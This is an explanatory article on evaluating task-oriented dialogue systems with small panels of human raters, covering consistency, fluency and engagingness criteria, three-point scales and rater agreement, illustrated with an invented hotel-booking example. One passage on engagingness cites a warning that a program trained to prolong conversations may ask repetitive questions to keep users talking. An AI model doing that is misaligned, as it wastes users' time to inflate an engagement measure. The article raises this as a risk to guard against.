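# Rating task-oriented dialogue systems for consistency, fluency and engagingness with a small panel of trained people

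## What a small-panel rating study is

A small-panel rating study measures the quality of a conversational program. A panel of about three to six trained people, called raters, reads the program's conversations and scores them on a short list of criteria, such as fluency. Researchers and developers often run these studies on task-oriented dialogue systems, which are conversational programs that help a user complete a specific task, such as booking a room, changing an order or finding a train.

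### Systems with a job to do

In an invented example, a user tells a task-oriented dialogue system that she needs a room in York for two people, for two nights from Friday 12 June. The system asks about price and parking, and she answers that she can pay up to £120 a night and will bring a car. It searches its hotel database and offers a double room at the Minster Lodge for £105, with breakfast included and free parking. She accepts and asks for the booking reference. The system makes the reservation, gives her the reference, and adds that breakfast costs £12 per person.

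*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) follows earlier work in describing a goal like hers as a set of constraints and requests. The constraints are the conditions the booking must meet: York, two guests, two nights from 12 June, at most £120, and a parking space. Her one request is the booking reference. Task success means the system did what the user needed. One can check it against the goal or the record the dialogue leaves in the database.

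Open-ended chat leaves no such record, because a companion program that talks about films or pets has no constraints to meet. Its makers usually want the conversation to last, whereas the ideal booking dialogue reaches its goal in as few exchanges as possible. Researchers therefore evaluate the two differently. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers who work on systems for specific domains rely on targeted measures such as the task success rate. Open-ended chat calls for broader judgements of whether a conversation is engaging, interesting and coherent. A panel that scores a booking assistant for engagingness is therefore applying a standard from chat to a task-oriented system.

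### Why people still read the dialogues

A program can often check task success without anyone reading the dialogue. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) did this for 9,000 simulated hotel and restaurant dialogues in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. They counted a dialogue as successful if the system's final reservation request had the correct value in every required field, and 85.27% passed. Separately, 89.94% of dialogues reached the user's closing phrase within a set length. The two figures can differ because a dialogue can reach the closing phrase without producing a reservation.

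The York booking would pass the success check because the database record has the right hotel, dates, guests and parking, and doesn't show the contradiction about breakfast. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues found larger effects that a success rate doesn't measure. When their system adapted its manner to the user's behaviour, language-model judges (language models prompted to score dialogues in place of, or alongside, human raters) preferred the adapted version in 60% of pairs and the plain one in 35%, but rated the adapted version less truthful. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use software tools, therefore gives a yes-or-no verdict on each thing the user needed and scores dialogue quality separately.

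Automatic checks can also conflict with people's judgments of whether a dialogue succeeded. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test in which a program compares the final state of a database with the expected one. The participants judged 70.6% of the dialogues that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality hardly differed between passed and failed dialogues.

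It is unclear how much of this is the program's fault. Later audits found errors in some of the tasks and checks in that version of τ-bench, and a yes-or-no check cannot distinguish a botched booking from a correct refusal. But people also misjudge success, as in laboratory work cited by Deriu and colleagues, where users forgot what their task required. A careful study therefore reports both the success check and the ratings, and treats neither as a substitute for the other.

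One reason to use a panel instead of the users themselves is that users forget parts of the conversation. They also interpret questionnaire items differently from one another, and optional feedback probably leans towards conversations that went well. Outside raters can learn a common set of instructions and go back over a dialogue before they score it.

An assistant can ask about a price in many good ways, so comparing its words with a model answer cannot replace reading the conversation. Language-model judges now do much of this reading, but their scores need to be checked, usually against those of a human panel. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), for example, compares judges' scores with those of three people who each scored the same 150 customer-service transcripts. However, Mehri and colleagues note that people's ratings of the same utterance often differ significantly, and that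 one person's scores may shift with mood.

### Two assistants, 100 dialogues, 900 scores

In a hypothetical study, two booking assistants, A and B, each attempt the same 50 booking goals, such as a weekend in York, producing 100 dialogues. Three raters each score every dialogue from 1 to 3, with 3 the best, on consistency (roughly, whether the assistant contradicts itself), fluency (whether its language reads well) and engagingness (whether it holds the user's interest). The study therefore requires 300 readings and produces 900 scores.

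The parts of this design are common. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018) had crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, score chat programs on the same three criteria, though from 1 to 5. *A Model-Agnostic Data Manipulation Method for Persona-based Dialogue Generation* (2022) gives a scale from 1 to 3 for fluency, where 1 means the text is broken or very hard to understand and 2 means it is basically fluent but flawed. *HierTOD* (2024) used a small panel to evaluate a task-oriented system. Five people with experience building conversational systems rated dialogues for relevance, coherence, fluency and helpfulness.

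Three is also the usual number of raters. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a median of three among recent papers on generated text that gave the number. The most common choices were three (32%) and two (20%). Earlier, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found three ratings per item in 57% of the rating experiments they gathered from a 2019 conference.

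Panels are small largely because rating takes so much time. If each dialogue takes five minutes to rate, three people rating 100 dialogues each need 25 hours in total, and ten people would need about 83. Trained experts usually agree with one another more than crowdworkers do, according to Mehri and colleagues, but they are harder to recruit.

Suppose that the York dialogue came from assistant A, and that the raters gave it these nine scores:

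| Criterion | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Fluency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Engagingness | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |

All three noticed the breakfast and differed over how much it mattered. To get from here to a system average, one adds up the 150 consistency scores that A's 50 dialogues received, three per dialogue, and divides by 150. If they add up to 372, A's average is 2.48. The same sum for each criterion and each assistant, with the automatic success check alongside, might give:

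| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| Fluency | 2.86 | 2.88 |
| Engagingness | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| Correct bookings | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

Merging the three criteria into a single score would hide the differences between the assistants in the booking example. Both would score exactly 2.49, even though A contradicts itself less and B is livelier. *ToolTurns* combines five aspects of quality into one score, with weights of 0.30 for correctness and 0.10 for adaptability. Weighting does not remove the problem, because the choice of weights can decide which assistant ranks higher. Here, A would come out ahead if the weight of consistency were doubled, and B would if the weight of engagingness were doubled instead.

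### What one might want the scores to answer

When three people rate a dialogue, a one-point change by one of them moves its average by a third of a point, on a scale that spans only two points. The York dialogue averaged 1.67 for consistency, but it would have averaged 2.00 if the second rater had given it a 2 like the others. How much this matters when judging a particular dialogue depends on agreement, which is how often raters give the same dialogue the same score, or how close their scores are. Agreement can be low even on a simple question. When Shoaeinaeini and colleagues asked people which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying, with ties allowed, the annotators gave the same answer 47.4% of the time.

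More often the purpose is to find out whether A is better than B, and the panel is better suited to this. A single point now moves a system's average by less than 0.01, so occasional slips matter little. All three raters score both assistants, so a rater who is strict with everyone lowers both averages and does little harm to the comparison. But another 50 goals might have favoured B, and the gap may come from one person's taste. A's lead in consistency is 0.14, or 21 points over 150 scores. A single rater who placed A one point above B on 21 of the 50 goals would produce all of it, even if the other two saw no difference.

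Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the dialogues rather than noise from the raters. Raters can agree closely and still produce unreliable scores. Both assistants average close to 3 for fluency, so the raters will agree on most dialogues simply because they give nearly everything a 3. The few lower scores may be accidents, in which case the scores are almost no help in telling which dialogues are more fluent.

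With only three raters, the hardest thing to establish is whether other raters and the users themselves would agree with them. Adding dialogues does not help much, because using 500 goals instead of 50 would mostly give a very precise measure of the same three people's tastes.

Deriu and colleagues report a 2013 comparison in which outside judges' ratings correlated with users' ratings at 0.66, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that expert ratings can replace users' own. That seems generous, because if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.66 means the two groups put about one pair of dialogues in four in opposite orders.

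Two panels can differ far more than that. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examined existing scores for 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems, all rated by three experts and five crowdworkers on criteria that included consistency and fluency. Each panel's average scores were reliable. For fluency, the reliability was 0.89 for the experts and 0.82 for the crowdworkers, where 1 would mean no noise. Yet the two panels' averages correlated at only 0.05 on fluency and 0.01 on consistency. The panels would also have led to different conclusions about the systems. Differences between systems accounted for 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the criterion, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would produce.

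The panels rated summaries, not dialogues, and they worked under different conditions. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's earlier scores in the second. Narayanan does not identify the cause of the gap or claim that either panel was right. But if both panels had measured fluency with so little noise, their scores would have been related, so at least one panel was measuring something else.

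That is a failure of validity, which is whether a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had done such work. They argue that teams too often treat agreement as proof of validity, when people can agree because they all misread the concept, or followed an unclear instruction, in the same way. In the booking example, three raters who took "consistency" to mean an even, polite tone could agree perfectly by all giving the York dialogue a 3, even though the guest still would not know whether she had paid for breakfast.

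## Defining consistency, fluency and engagingness

Raters might take "consistency" to mean an even, polite tone, as some researchers have. In the research literature, the word has referred to at least six properties of a dialogue, and the meanings of "fluency" and "engagingness" vary too. Part of the problem is that the three criteria come from work on chat, where a program has to maintain a character but doesn't have to get details such as a booking right.

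### From chat about pets to hotel bookings

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018) used consistency, fluency and engagingness together. It introduced Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers who each played an invented character. At least five short sentences described this character, or persona, for example that the speaker is a vegetarian and likes swimming. Chat programs of the time had no stable personality, soon lost track of the conversation and fell back on answers such as "I don't know". The researchers hoped that a persona would help, and their criteria suited that aim. After chatting with a program, a crowdworker scored its fluency, then its engagingness "disregarding fluency", then the consistency of its persona. The instructions gave "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" as their one example of inconsistency.

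The results suggest why one might score consistency and engagingness separately. With a persona, the best type of program averaged 3.44 for consistency, up from 3.36 without one, and 3.50 for engagingness, down from 3.88. There were 100 dialogues per version, and single scores typically differed from the average by about a point, so the gain in consistency could easily be chance, but the loss in engagingness is less likely to be. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) points out that a program can even become perfectly consistent by making boring remarks that hardly vary.

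Some later work on personas kept all three criteria, including *Learning to Predict Persona Information for Dialogue Personalization without Explicit Persona Description* (2021) and *Call for Customized Conversation* (2021), which applied them to programs that also draw on factual knowledge. But the three criteria never became a standard. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on open-ended chat from 2018 onwards. In 16 of them, people rated dialogues on named criteria. These papers used 21 different names in total, 11 of which occurred only once. Fluency was rated in nine papers, consistency in three, and engagingness only in the Persona-Chat paper.

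Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, used exactly these three criteria with a panel of 15, five times the usual size. They took 100 Persona-Chat conversations and made five versions of each, with one speaker's replies coming from a different source every time. Each judge read all 500 and marked, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the dialogue was fluent, engaging and consistent, which produced 22,500 ratings. The definitions took a line each:

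- Fluency: whether the dialogue is "naturally articulated as written by a human"
- Engagingness: whether it is "interesting and pleasant to read"
- Consistency: whether it is "without contradictions across sentences"

These definitions did not separate the criteria. Every version chose its replies from the same lists of human-written sentences, yet the version that chose at random scored lowest for fluency. In one dialogue, a speaker asks whether the other eats meat and gets a reply about playing the guitar and piano, which is good English but does not answer the question.

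The judges' average scores on each criterion also correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the same computer estimate of how human-like the replies were. Two sets of scores that both correlate at 0.90 with a third must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more, so the judges were largely giving the same verdict on all three criteria. Misplaced replies may actually harm all three qualities, or the judges may have let a general impression affect their score on each criterion, which is called the halo effect.

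In task-oriented work, the three terms appear separately and with new meanings. In *Retrospective and Prospective Mixture-of-Generators for Task-oriented Dialogue Response Generation* (Pei, Ren and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers judged replies about trains, hotels and restaurants for informativeness, consistency and overall satisfactoriness. *AdaCoach* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes software that marks trainee customer-service staff on fluency, consistency and compliance with the rules. The five raters in *HierTOD* scored fluency but not consistency. None of these studies included engagingness. It is unclear how much the researchers borrowed from persona chat and how much they just chose the same ordinary words. Either way, a team that wants to score a booking assistant on all three criteria has to write its own definitions.

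### Six meanings of "consistency"

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues define consistency as the absence of contradictions, which is the meaning closest to everyday use. Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, say they follow the Persona-Chat procedure, but they define consistency as "how likely the generated text is related to the input dialogue history". This differs from the absence of contradictions, because a reply can be closely related to the history and still contradict it.

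Pei and colleagues call a reply consistent if it is "semantically aligned with the ground truth response", meaning the reply that a person gave at the same point in a recorded conversation. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), who work on characters for an online game, define consistency as "Role and Logical Coherence" in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* and give top marks to a program that stays in character without contradicting itself. In *AdaCoach*, consistency is the proportion of a trainee's replies that resemble the standard ones in a script. Finch and Choi found a paper that defined consistency as "Whether the reply is fluent and grammatical".

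The York dialogue passes under some of these meanings and fails under others. Suppose a human clerk, handling the same request in a recorded conversation, offered the Abbey Guest House instead of the Minster Lodge, and that the company's script has staff read back the dates before booking, a step the assistant skipped.

| Meaning of "consistency" | York dialogue | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No contradiction between sentences | Fails | Breakfast is included, then costs £12 |
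| Fit with the dialogue history | Passes | Every reply takes up what the guest has just said |
| Match with a reference answer | Fails | The clerk offered another hotel |
| Keeping to a role | Passes | The assistant remains a courteous booking clerk |
| Closeness to a script | Fails | It did not read back the dates |
| Correct grammar | Passes | The sentences contain no errors |

The guest would certainly complain about the first of the three failures. She might wish the assistant had read back the dates, but the choice of a different hotel is not a fault if the room suits her.

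Rating scales from persona chat also transfer badly to task-oriented dialogue. In *Learning to Memorize Entailment and Discourse Relations for Persona-Consistent Dialogues* (2023), four annotators gave a reply 1 if it did not match the persona, 2 if it was irrelevant to the persona and 3 if it was consistent with it. A booking assistant has no hobbies or pets to mention, so nearly everything useful it says, such as that parking is free, would earn a 2.

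A guest making a booking needs to be able to rely on what the assistant tells her, so its statements should agree with one another, with the conditions she has stated, and with the database. The York dialogue fails on the first of these. An assistant fails on the second if the guest sets a limit of £120 and it offers a room at £135 without comment. Even if it repeats £135 to the end and so never contradicts itself, it has ignored her limit. It would not have ignored the limit if it had said that it could find nothing below £135. An assistant fails on the third if it promises free parking throughout but the hotel's record lists a charge of £10 a night. Nobody can detect this error from the dialogue alone, so raters need the relevant record beside the transcript.

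The success check already covers the reservation itself, so the panel's attention is best spent on what the assistant says in its own words.

Earlier papers have divided consistency into separate criteria. *Bilateral Personalized Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Learning* (2021) distinguishes consistency with the user's or the program's profile from consistency with the context, but its three annotators gave each reply one combined score. In *ComperDial*, Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues (2024) use separate questions for whether a reply is consistent with the dialogue history, whether it fits the speaker's persona, and whether it follows naturally from the previous remark, which they call coherence.

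A booking panel could adapt their procedure for whole dialogues, in which six trained raters first gave each dialogue an overall score, then marked which criteria explained any low score. Each rater on the booking panel would give one score for consistency and tick whether the conflict was with the assistant's own words, the user's conditions or the database. Raters spend most of their time reading, so the ticks add little work, and developers can use them to decide whether to look for a faulty memory or a faulty database lookup. Three separate scores are worth the extra effort only if the study has to compare assistants on each kind of conflict.

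### What is left of fluency

Finch and Choi found that some researchers defined fluency as correct grammar, others as natural wording and others as being understandable. They treated all three as versions of one criterion, grammaticality. Wakaki and colleagues combined natural wording and being understandable in one question, whether replies are "fluent, natural, and understandable".

A booking assistant's reply can be grammatical, natural or clear without being all three. "The accommodation in respect of which you enquired is available" is grammatical and easy enough to follow, but few clerks would write it. "Got you a double, two nights, £105 each" is natural and clear, though a strict grammarian would object. "Your rate is non-flex, room only, with BB on supplement" might come naturally to someone in the hotel trade, but a guest could read it twice without learning whether she can cancel.

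Some definitions of fluency are broader still. *Learning to Memorize Entailment and Discourse Relations for Persona-Consistent Dialogues* counts coherence as part of fluency, and Zhou, Li and Li define fluency as how likely it is that a person produced the text. Under either definition, a rater might mark down the breakfast contradiction for fluency as well as consistency.

Fluency, meaning grammar and naturalness, used to separate chat programs well. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* the programs' average fluency ran from 2.14 to 3.97, a gap of 46% of the scale's range. Peng, Tan and colleagues had five experts hold 20 conversations with each of four recent systems and rate them from 1 to 4. Average fluency ran from 2.99 to 3.10, a gap of only 4%. Consistency separated these systems no better, but engagingness varied more, from 2.56 to 2.79. The fluency averages were well below full marks,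 so the experts apparently found much the same small flaws in every system. More capable models have appeared since, and there is little reason to expect wider gaps among them.

Good grammar also doesn't show that a conversation went well. Either Finch, a researcher with over three years' experience of dialogue systems, or her co-author Choi rated 100 conversations with a chatbot from a university competition. The conversations rated lowest for overall quality averaged 5.00 out of 5 for grammaticality, while the three rated highest averaged 4.33. Finch and Choi suggest that better conversations tend to be longer, which gives the chatbot more chances to make a grammatical mistake. People had written most of this chatbot's replies, so high grammaticality scores were to be expected, but a panel rating a current language model faces a similar problem.

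Grammar may still be worth scoring for a very small model, a language the model has had little training in, or an older template-based system that produces errors such as "1 rooms for 2 night". For other systems, ease of understanding is the part of fluency most worth scoring. A current model can write faultless English and still leave the user unsure whether £105 is the price per night or for the whole stay, or which day "next Friday" is. A panel can detect these differences in clarity, and they affect what the user does next.

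### Engagingness when someone wants a room

Definitions of engagingness differ in whether they concern the reader, the user or the system's replies. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues had their judges consider whether a dialogue was pleasant to read. Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Engagement*, define engagement as the user's inclination to continue interacting with the system. Wakaki and colleagues consider whether the replies are interesting and "indicate active involvement".

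One reason to rate engagingness in booking dialogues is that some users give up when the assistant is unengaging. An assistant that answers "Yes" to a question about parking and "No" to one about breakfast, but never suggests a next step, leaves all the work to the guest, who may close the window and telephone the hotel. Consistency and fluency ratings would miss this problem because every statement was consistent and easy to understand. The success check would record the failure but not its cause.

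Chat research offers some indirect support. Peng, Tan and colleagues trained a program to imitate players talking to characters in an online game, including when they stopped. The length of its conversations correlated at 0.74 with that of real players' conversations, so the decision to leave seems to depend partly on how the conversation is going. They then trained a chat model to keep this simulated player from leaving, and the model's conversations with people grew from an average of 4.53 exchanges to 4.95. But people who chat to a game character for fun probably leave for different reasons from people looking for a hotel.

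The same result also shows the danger of treating length as success. The organisers of the Alexa Prize, the competition that Finch and Choi's chatbot entered, measured engagement by the number of turns and the total time. Ghazarian and colleagues object that two parties who keep misunderstanding each other also talk for a long time. Peng, Tan and colleagues warn that a program trained to prolong conversations may ask repetitive questions or find other ways to keep the user talking. In a booking, an extra exchange is usually a drawback. Pei and colleagues found that their system sometimes gave redundant and lengthy replies, which they said needed fixing for users' sake.

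Even in chat, lively replies can become tiresome over a whole dialogue. Wakaki and colleagues had raters score replies one at a time and also score whole dialogues. In one example, a system that wrote long, eager replies averaged 3.76 for individual replies but scored 3.00 for the whole dialogue, while a plainer system rose from 2.86 to 3.67. The researchers found the same problem in other dialogues, where the replies were informative but always long.

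Outside raters may be especially poor judges of engagingness because they aren't waiting for a booking themselves, and may welcome a joke after reading 60 nearly identical reservations. In the hypothetical study, assistant B led A by 0.12 on engagingness. That lead is a point in B's favour if it came from suggesting useful next steps, but the guest might well have preferred A if B had chatted about York Minster before confirming the room.

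The case against rating engagingness therefore seems stronger as long as raters use a definition made for chat. There is still a real risk that users give up, but it can be measured in other ways. One is to ask whether the person would use the system again. This question penalises both curt and long-winded assistants, and it is close to what a hotel company wants to know. Users can answer it for themselves, but a panel can only guess for them. The answer also depends heavily on whether the booking succeeded, so it works better as an overall verdict than as a third criterion. For a system already in use, the developers can count how many people abandon a booking and how many exchanges the others need.

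A study that has to keep the name "engagingness", perhaps to compare its results with earlier ones, can add an end point to Ghazarian and colleagues' definition, so that raters judge whether the user would willingly continue until the booking is complete. Keeping the name does not make the scores comparable with those from chat, so the study's report should include the definition.

### One question for each criterion

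The questions below are short enough to keep in view while rating. Each comes with a case on which sensible raters might disagree, and a ruling on it. Another team could reasonably rule differently, as long as all its raters know the ruling before they start. The descriptions of what earns a 1, a 2 or a 3 can build on these questions.

| Criterion | Question for the rater | Borderline case | Ruling |
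|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do the assistant's statements agree with one another, with the user's conditions and with the database? | The assistant says breakfast is included, then corrects itself before the guest accepts the room | Consistent, because she decides on the right information. The same correction after the booking is a fault |
| Fluency | Could the user understand every reply on first reading? | "Booked. Ref 7QK2. Fri 12 June, 2 nights." | Fluent, because it is clipped but clear |
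| Engagingness | Would a user with this goal willingly carry on until the booking was complete? | After giving the reference, the assistant adds a sentence about evensong at the Minster | No effect, because the guest need not answer. A question about her sightseeing plans before the booking is a fault |

The ruling on fluency differs from some practice in persona chat. The rating instructions in *A Model-Agnostic Data Manipulation Method for Persona-based Dialogue Generation* include the comment "Fluent but too simple" on the reply "i travel a lot", given to someone who has asked about hobbies. That reply does little to keep a chat about hobbies going, but a guest who has just booked a room may want only the reference and the dates.

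## Choosing a three-point scale and writing its levels

Raters answer the question for each criterion with a number. On a scale from 1 to 3, 1 usually means bad, 2 acceptable and 3 good. Raters can interpret these words differently, so the team writes a level description for each score, explaining when to give it and including examples.

The best reason to use only three levels is that a team can describe and teach each one. Raters tend to disagree about dialogues near the boundary between two levels, so each boundary needs a ruling and some examples. With three criteria, a team would have to explain 6 boundaries on a three-point scale (two per criterion) and 18 on a seven-point scale. The team can fairly easily write down what separates a clear reply from a confusing one, but would find it much harder to write down what separates a 5 from a 6.

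Speed is a weaker argument for a three-point scale. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, mostly students, try scales of different lengths and rate how quick they were to use, from 0 to 100. The three-point scale averaged 86.8, the seven-point scale 83.5 and a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 70.6. Panel members spend most of their time reading, so choosing three levels over seven would make even less difference to their speed.

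### Crowding at 2 and at 3

A three-point scale loses some distinctions. If one assistant asks the guest one needless question and another asks four, both may get a 2 for engagingness. Averaging over raters recovers some of the detail, because three raters can produce seven different averages from 1 to 3. But fractional averages occur only when the raters disagree. If all three have learned to give both assistants a 2, the averages won't show the difference.

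Scores often crowd at 2 because raters choose it when they are unsure, or because the level description mentions "minor problems", which almost any long dialogue has. Crowding at 3, called a ceiling effect, is the greater risk with current systems. Suppose 90% of an assistant's fluency scores are 3 and the rest are 2. Its average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The highest possible average is 3.0, so a better assistant can score at most 0.1 higher, while a worse one can score up to 1.9 lower. The scale can therefore show that a new version is less fluent, but it can hardly show an improvement.

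In the hypothetical study, assistant A averages 2.86 for fluency and assistant B averages 2.88. Over 150 scores, B's total is 3 points higher than A's, and a perfect assistant's total would be only 21 points higher. Having most scores at the top of the scale also makes some measures of agreement hard to interpret.

If too many dialogues get the top score, adding levels does not necessarily help. Even on a five-point scale, Finch and Choi's chatbot got top marks for grammaticality in its worst conversations. New levels are useful only if they separate the dialogues that now share the top score. Setting harder booking goals, such as having a guest change her dates halfway through, can also help because the assistants will make more mistakes.

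### Ordered scores and evenly spaced scores

A three-point scale ranks dialogues, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. An average treats the two steps as equal. If one assistant's four dialogues score 2, 2, 2 and 2 and another's score 1, 1, 3 and 3, both assistants average 2.00. A hotel might well prefer the first, because all its dialogues are acceptable, while half of the second's are good and half are bad.

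Adding levels to the scale does not remove the error that comes from the ordered nature of the scores. *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (2025), a review of research on survey scales, lists this error among the difficulties that remain with any number of levels.

Unequal steps can even change which assistant is ahead. The consistency averages in the hypothetical study might come from these scores:

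| Consistency score | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 (16%) | 9 (6%) |
| 2 | 30 (20%) | 81 (54%) |
| 3 | 96 (64%) | 60 (40%) |
| Average | 2.48 | 2.34 |

A gets more top scores than B but also nearly three times as many 1s. If a 2 does one unit of harm and a 1 does *h* units, A's total harm is 24*h* + 30 and B's is 9*h* + 81. The two are equal when *h* is 3.4. Averaging the scores sets *h* to 2, which puts A ahead. But if a 1 means the guest pays more than she expected and a 2 means the assistant named the wrong floor, *h* could easily be above 3.4, which would make B the better assistant.

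The average is a safe guide to which assistant is better when one has both more 3s and fewer 1s than the other, because that assistant leads however the levels are spaced. When one assistant has more 3s but also more 1s, as here, the study should report the share of each score and let readers decide how bad a 1 is. It should also report shares when a 1 stands for a serious failure or when nearly every score is a 3. An average of 2.9 can mean that 10% of the scores were 2 and the rest were 3, or that 5% were 1 and the rest were 3. Three shares take up little room, so a study can always report them, with the average beside them for comparison with earlier work.

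### What survey research found about scale length

The classic defence of short scales is Matell and Jacoby's 1971 paper "Three-Point Likert Scales Are Good Enough" (a Likert scale asks how far someone agrees with a statement). Sauro's *Is a Three-Point Scale Good Enough?* describes the study, in which 360 psychology students each completed one of 18 versions of a questionnaire about their values, with between 2 and 19 possible answers to each question, and repeated it three weeks later. The number of possible answers made little difference to reliability or validity. But the questionnaire had 60 questions, so rounding errors on one could cancel out against errors on another. A booking panel gives a dialogue only one score per criterion, so there are no other questions to offset a rounding error.

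Lehmann and Hulbert replied in 1972 by simulating scales with three to nine points. According to Sauro, they concluded that two or three points are probably enough for an average over many people and questions, but that a study focused on individual scales needs at least five or six.

Preston and Colman tested this on people. Each participant thought of a shop or restaurant they had visited and rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness, on scales of every length from 2 to 11 points and on one from 0 to 100. They also rated the place overall. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again. The last row of the table shows how well participants thought each scale let them express their feelings, rated out of 100.

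| Measure | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points | 9 points | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second answers | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with the overall rating | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Let people express their feelings | 40.0 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 79.3 |

The three-point scale did worst on the first two measures, worse even than the two-point scale. If we treat the first row as the reliability of the scores, the share of noise falls from 14% with three points to 7% with seven. The differences in the second row are small enough to be due to chance.

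Later studies mostly agree that three points are too few for a questionnaire, but differ on how much worse they are. Sauro reports an experiment in which Lewis gave 242 people a usability questionnaire with 3, 5, 7 or 11 points. Reliability was 0.61 with three points, which Sauro considers unacceptable, and the longer scales differed little. *Does the number of response options matter?* describes a larger experiment, in which 1,358 students took a personality test with 2 to 11 options or a slider. Scales with two to five options were less precise, but validity did not follow the same pattern. Simms, the psychologist who led the research, argues in University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019) that scales with more than six options only look more precise, because people cannot make such fine distinctions.

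A booking panel differs from these surveys in two ways. The survey participants were describing their own opinions, and in Preston and Colman's study only the ends of each scale had labels. Someone who thinks the service was "fairly good" cannot express that precisely when the only choices are 1, 2 and 3. But a trained rater deciding whether a guest would have to reread a reply may have no finer opinion to express.

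The surveys also mostly measured whether people repeated their own answers, but a panel needs different people to give the same score. Older evidence on how the number of points affects agreement between raters is divided. According to Preston and Colman, Bendig found in the 1950s that agreement was about the same with three, five, seven or nine points, while a 1985 simulation showed it improving up to seven. The survey results are therefore a good reason to use at least five points for a broad impression, such as overall satisfaction, but a much weaker reason to do so for a criterion with well-described levels.

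### Free numbers, sliders and fault labels

Some researchers have avoided short scales. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four ways of rating chat replies, with 40 crowdworkers using each. All of them rated the readability and coherence of replies from three systems in 50 conversations. One group used a six-point scale, and another gave each reply any number from 0 to 999, with a human reply fixed at 100 for comparison. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the six-point ratings reached 0.59 for readability and 0.77 for coherence, while the 0 to 999 ratings reached 0.95 and 0.92. The 0.95 was the only one of these figures that missed the study's threshold for statistical significance.

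When the raters used free numbers, they may have been agreeing about something other than the qualities they were asked to rate. Their scores for readability and coherence correlated with each other at 0.79 when they used free numbers, but at only 0.1 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the fixed value of 100 pulled both scores towards it. A halo effect could also explain the correlation. Either would be a serious drawback for a panel that wants separate scores for consistency, fluency and engagingness. Free numbers also took longer, at about 43 minutes per rater compared with 33. Large language models have since replaced the kind of systems that were rated, and many differences that were obvious then would not come up now.

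In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) used a slider from 0 to 100. About 250 crowdworkers chatted with several systems and rated each conversation on seven statements, such as whether the chatbot was consistent throughout. The researchers removed everyone who failed to rate a deliberately bad chatbot lower than the others, which left 173 people. To correct for severity, a rater's tendency to score lower than others, they subtracted each person's average from their scores and divided by the spread of those scores. When they repeated the whole study, the ten systems' overall scores correlated at 0.969 with those from the first run.

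Ji and colleagues did not try a shorter scale, so their result does not show that the slider was responsible for ranking the systems in the same order twice. The systems also differed widely in quality, which makes a repeated order easier to get. The researchers expect a lot of random error in any single slider score and rely on large samples to cancel it out. A panel of three is too small to cancel out individual raters' habits this way. The researchers' correction for severity also doesn't suit a three-point scale with a ceiling, because it divides by the spread of each rater's scores, which is zero for a rater who gives every dialogue a 3.

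Raters can also mark specific faults instead of scoring on a scale. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, wrote 16 yes-or-no labels for individual replies, including whether the chatbot contradicts itself and whether it ignores what the user just said. Paid annotators applied these labels to 400 conversations with four chatbots chosen in 2021, and others scored the same conversations from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. In the 100 conversations that two people labelled independently, annotators agreed more closely on most of the fault labels than on the ratings.

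The researchers also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots each measure could distinguish, using 32 conversations per chatbot. Labeling replies for self-contradiction separated five pairs, while rating the consistency of whole conversations from 1 to 5 separated only two. Rating the consistency of each reply from 1 to 5 also separated only two, which suggests that the labels' advantage did not come simply from judging every reply. But the label for contradicting the user separated just one pair, perhaps because the four chatbots made that mistake about equally often.

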